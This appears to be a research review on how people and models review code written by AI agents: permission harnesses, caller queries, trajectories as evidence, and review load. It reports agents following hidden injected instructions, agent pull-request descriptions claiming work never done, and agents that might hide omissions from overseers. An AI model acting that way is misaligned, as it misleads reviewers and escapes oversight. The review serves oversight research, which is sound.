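A harness can enforce limits without analyzing the code's structure. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets an agent's permissions for a task before the agent reads any of the project, then checks every tool call against them. The researchers tested it by hiding malicious instructions where the agent would find them, which is a different danger from an overeager agent. With CapScope, agents carried out those instructions in 3 of 75 runs and completed 68 of the 75 repairs. Under other arrangements, they carried out the instructions in 33 to 47 of 75 runs. CapScope can't prevent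 an agent from misusing a permission it has, so an agent allowed to edit `subscriptions/renewal.py` could still rewrite the whole file.

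## Do structured queries help reviewers judge the resulting code?

An agent can stay within its task and still get the code wrong, so someone has to review the change before it becomes part of the project. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which shows the reviewer the changed lines (the diff) and a short description. Structured queries could help if they leave evidence that a reviewer can use quickly.

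Speed matters because agents have multiplied the changes that need review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

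The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse changes any more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. So at this company, a model is now more likely than a person to read any evidence that a structured query leaves.

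### What the diff leaves out

Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, list eleven things a reviewer may need to know and ask what an agent's trajectory could supply for each. Seven come from an earlier study of 900 review discussions. The researchers added the last four in the table below because these recur in studies of AI-written code.

| What the reviewer needs | What the trajectory could supply |
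|---|---|
| Whether another solution would be better | Edits the agent dropped or reversed, and the checks that followed |
| A correct understanding of the change | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept |
| The reason for the change | The same stated reasoning |
| The surrounding code | Files the agent read but didn't change, and search results it never opened |
| Whether the change is necessary | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit |
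| Specialized expertise | Nothing |
| Whether to split the change | Edits grouped by the sub-goal they served |
| Evidence of testing | Checks run after the last edit, who wrote them and how they ended |
| Impact and completeness | Searches for uses of each edited function, results opened and callers tested |
| Whether the description matches the code | Claims in the agent's final message, compared with recorded events |
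| Which AI made the change | The agent, the model and the task prompt |

A reviewer can fully answer only the last of these questions from the trajectory. For most of the others, the trajectory contains signals that the reviewer still has to interpret. For example, a passing test may not have exercised the change.

Reviewers of human work can fill many of these gaps by asking the author. An agent's description of its work is a poor substitute, because it may include work the agent never did. Estes and colleagues cite a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which this was the most common mismatch between description and code.

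They propose a program that would use fixed rules to extract the evidence from the trajectory and cite the step each item came from. A second program would confirm that the cited step exists and contains the quoted text. This check would catch invented citations, but not wrong conclusions drawn from real steps. The researchers have not yet tested the proposal on reviewers.

### Tracing the callers of `charge()`

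The choice of search tool matters most for judging a change's impact and completeness. The proposed rules cover whether the agent searched for references to each function it edited, how many of the results it opened, and whether any check exercised the callers it found. The two logs of the `charge()` fix differ greatly on these points.

| Question about `charge()` | Log with a caller query | Log with text search |
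|---|---|---|
| Did the agent look for references? | Yes, because the query names the function and asks for its callers | Probably, but the agent could have wanted the definition or a help page |
| How many results did it open? | Three callers out of three | Five files out of 16, including the battery code |
| Did any check exercise the callers? | Unclear without the test runs | Unclear without the test runs |

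A simple program can fill in the first two rows for the caller query by comparing the list of callers with the files the agent opened later. For text search, the same program would report five files out of 16, which makes a thorough agent look careless. If the agent had skipped `invoices/settle.py`, the text search count would fall only to four out of 16, which a reviewer would hardly notice, while the caller query count would fall from three out of three to two out of three.

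A narrower search pattern would reduce this difference, and so would a program that checked the log against a call graph of its own.

Caller queries can also help with the third question, because tests are callers too. In an example from *SWE-Master*, a query for callers of `minimal_blocks`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, returned the function `sylow_subgroup` and the test `test_minimal_blocks`. A reviewer who sees this entry knows which test to look for in the rest of the log. The entry doesn't show whether any test covers `sylow_subgroup`, so the agent or the reviewer would need a second query to find out.

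However, a count that looks complete can mislead. The call graph omits the settings line `on_renewal: charge`, so the agent could open all three callers in the graph and still miss another way the function gets called.

The scheme also depends on agents running the right queries. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code rarely queried for callers, so the extracted evidence would usually show that the agent made no caller query.

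### Do trajectories help model reviewers?

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer finds more problems when it can see how an agent produced the code. Three combinations of model and harness each attempted the same 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. This produced 339 implementations, each with its trajectory.

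They also needed a list of problems for the reviewers to find. Every DeepSWE task has a hidden reference solution, so they had a model compare each implementation with that solution and write 882 review comments about the differences. To check the method, they tried a version of it on 100 pull requests by human developers, where it recovered about 81% of the comments human reviewers had made.

The reviewers in the main experiment were all models. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every implementation in two harnesses, Codex and GitHub Copilot, which makes six configurations. It could always read the diff and the project's code, and the researchers varied what else it received. The table shows average recall across the six configurations, where recall is the share of reference comments that the reviewer's comments matched.

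| What the reviewer had besides the diff and the code | All comments | Comments explaining a task failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | Not reported |
| Messages only | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| Evidence it selected from the trajectory | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% |
| Full trajectory, consulted only after reading the code | 27.08% | 32.49% |

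The full trajectory helped by less than three percentage points on average. In the two configurations where GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the code, recall fell slightly, by two comments in one and one comment in the other. The benefit may have been small partly because the reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory's text.

The evidence-linked map is a list of questions that the reviewing agent draws up from the trajectory before it looks at the code. For each question, the reviewer cites the events that prompted it and names a place in the code, a way it might fail and a check to run. One task required a FastAPI setting that could be on, off or unset. A group of pages that left it unset should inherit the setting of the group around it. In the trajectory, a test of conflicting settings failed, then passed after a repair. One question in the map was whether the repair still worked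 when groups were nested. The reviewer tried a nested case and found that the code had turned "unset" into "off", which blocked the outer setting.

Across the six configurations, the reviewers with the map wrote 1,994 comments and those with only the diff and the code wrote 1,945, so the map reviewers didn't score higher simply by writing more. They also missed some reference comments that the others matched. When Codex reviewed code by GPT-5.5, both kinds of reviewer matched the same 71 reference comments, the map reviewers alone matched another 58, and the others alone matched 28.

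### The case for reading only the messages

The result for messages weakens the case for structured tools. The messages view contained the user's request and everything the agent wrote, but no tool calls or tool results, and it still came within 1.3 percentage points of the map. When Luo and colleagues ran one configuration three times, the two views tied at 36.71%. Messages also cost less, at a median of $0.45 to $0.60 per review, depending on the configuration, compared with $1.13 to $2.06 for the map.

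Caller queries make the record of tool calls clearer, but these reviewers did nearly as well without that record. One likely reason is that agents state their assumptions in messages. In a task for cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects, the agent wrote that its new code would still use any custom conversion functions developers had registered. The reviewer registered a function that always returned an object containing 999, ran the new code and got 1, which showed that the code hadn't used the function. A log of searches could show that the agent had looked up those functions, but not that it assumed they would run.

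However, the map did better on the comments that matter most, those explaining why an implementation failed its task. It reached 40.40% on these comments, while messages reached 30.81%. The maps also drew heavily on tool records, as 98.58% of their 4,928 questions cited an event that contained a tool call or its output.

This supports keeping tool records but provides little evidence about search tools. The cited events could be test results, edits or file reads, and Luo and colleagues don't report how many were searches. The FastAPI question came from a failed test, which any agent with a shell would have recorded. The map reviewers also used 2.8 to 6.2 times as many input tokens as the diff-only reviewers, could run up to ten focused checks, and made a separate pass through the code. They traced callers themselves when following up a question, so some of the benefit may have come from the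 reviewer's knowledge of the code's structure rather than the coding agent's.

Only 51 of the 882 comments explained task failures. The average gives each configuration equal weight, so a configuration with few of these comments could change it substantially.

The comparison with the diff-only reviewers is also flawed because they received no description of the task, whereas every other view included the user's request. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user wanted, so a reviewer with the diff and the request would have been a fairer baseline. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, and the reference comments favor the design of one solution. Because the researchers never varied the coding agents' search tools, the experiment can't show whether trajectories with caller queries are more useful to a reviewer than trajectories with grep.

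Messages are also only as reliable as the agent that writes them. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 planted omissions, in which agents' own reports revealed 19. An agent that was hiding something would presumably reveal fewer, and the overseer would then have to rely on the tool calls instead.

### Giving reviewers the structure directly

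A reviewer can use structured queries even if the coding agent didn't. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested this on 1,438 short changes to projects in the programming language Go. A language server looked up the definition and uses of every name in the changed lines, and the researchers gave the results to a model reviewer. A review counted as successful if at least one of its comments led a second model to make exactly the revision the human developer had made.

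The reviewer succeeded on 21.83% of changes with no extra context, and on 25.59% when it also saw the surrounding function and similar-looking code from other files in the same commit. Adding the definitions and references as well did not raise the rate further. Sun and colleagues suggest that extra context can distract a model from problems it would otherwise catch.

This is the closest test of structured queries as an aid to review, and the result is discouraging. But it covers only changes of at most 20 lines that a human reviewer had already commented on. Comments on such short changes may rarely concern a caller in a distant file. The test also measured agreement with one human comment, so a reviewer that found a different but real problem got no credit.

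Guo and colleagues studied omissions, a type of defect for which callers should matter more. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real bugs in Python projects. 101 attempts failed the official tests, and in 76 of those the agent had left something out, such as a branch or a check. Omissions are hard to spot in a diff. One small model that saw only the diff accepted all nine omissions in a sample.

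The researchers then gave six reviewer models various kinds of evidence. None of the models did best with the full trajectory. A structured summary of the requirements and possible gaps helped them catch more bad patches but also led them to reject more good ones. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the bad patches and 86% of the good ones, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling them apart.

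The reviewers needed evidence that the patches had been checked. When Guo and colleagues gave them the results of the official tests, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. Those tests don't exist in ordinary work. When the researchers replaced them with generated tests and automatic error checks, the system caught 76% of the defective patches but still rejected 66% of the good ones.

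By this standard, a caller list mostly helps reviewers decide where to look, because the call graph behind it may be incomplete. For the `charge()` fix, a reviewer who sees the entry "two callers out of three opened" can check the unopened one, `invoices/settle.py`. Running a declined payment through that file would show whether leaving it unopened did any harm.

Many omissions don't involve callers. In one failed patch, the agent had to make Django reject values other than true and false. It added a check, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1. The agent had edited the right place, and no query about links between functions would have revealed the omission.

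### Human reviewers

Experiments with people are fewer and smaller. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks that came with the task. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases.

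They were also confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 such cases (79%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A recent failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between.

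Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary what people could see of the agent's work, and each task involved a single function, so a list of callers wouldn't have helped. Still, the study suggests reviewers need a reason to look closer when every check has passed. An entry reading "one caller never opened" might give them one.

An entry reading "three callers out of three opened" might make reviewers worse at judging the resulting code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the second study, participants found the fewest errors when they had a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

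For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the display and 73% with the log, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent judged it had met, even if the agent was wrong. A count of callers that looks complete could reassure a reviewer in the same way when the call graph behind it is incomplete.

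It isn't clear how much of this evidence reviewers would read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Those are stated intentions, though, and at the company He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment. That share held steady as AI came to write most of the code.

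Two research groups plan more direct tests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviews 50 documents about changes to code review. Of these, 22 raise the problem that the prompts and actions behind agent-written code get lost, but none tested whether keeping them helps reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan to give developers either the diff alone or the diff with one addition, which will be the prompt, a short summary or the full session record. They will measure the defects developers find, their false alarms and the time they take. Estes and colleagues plan to compare the diff, the raw trajectory and their extracted evidence, and their main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. Neither group plans to vary how the coding agent searches.
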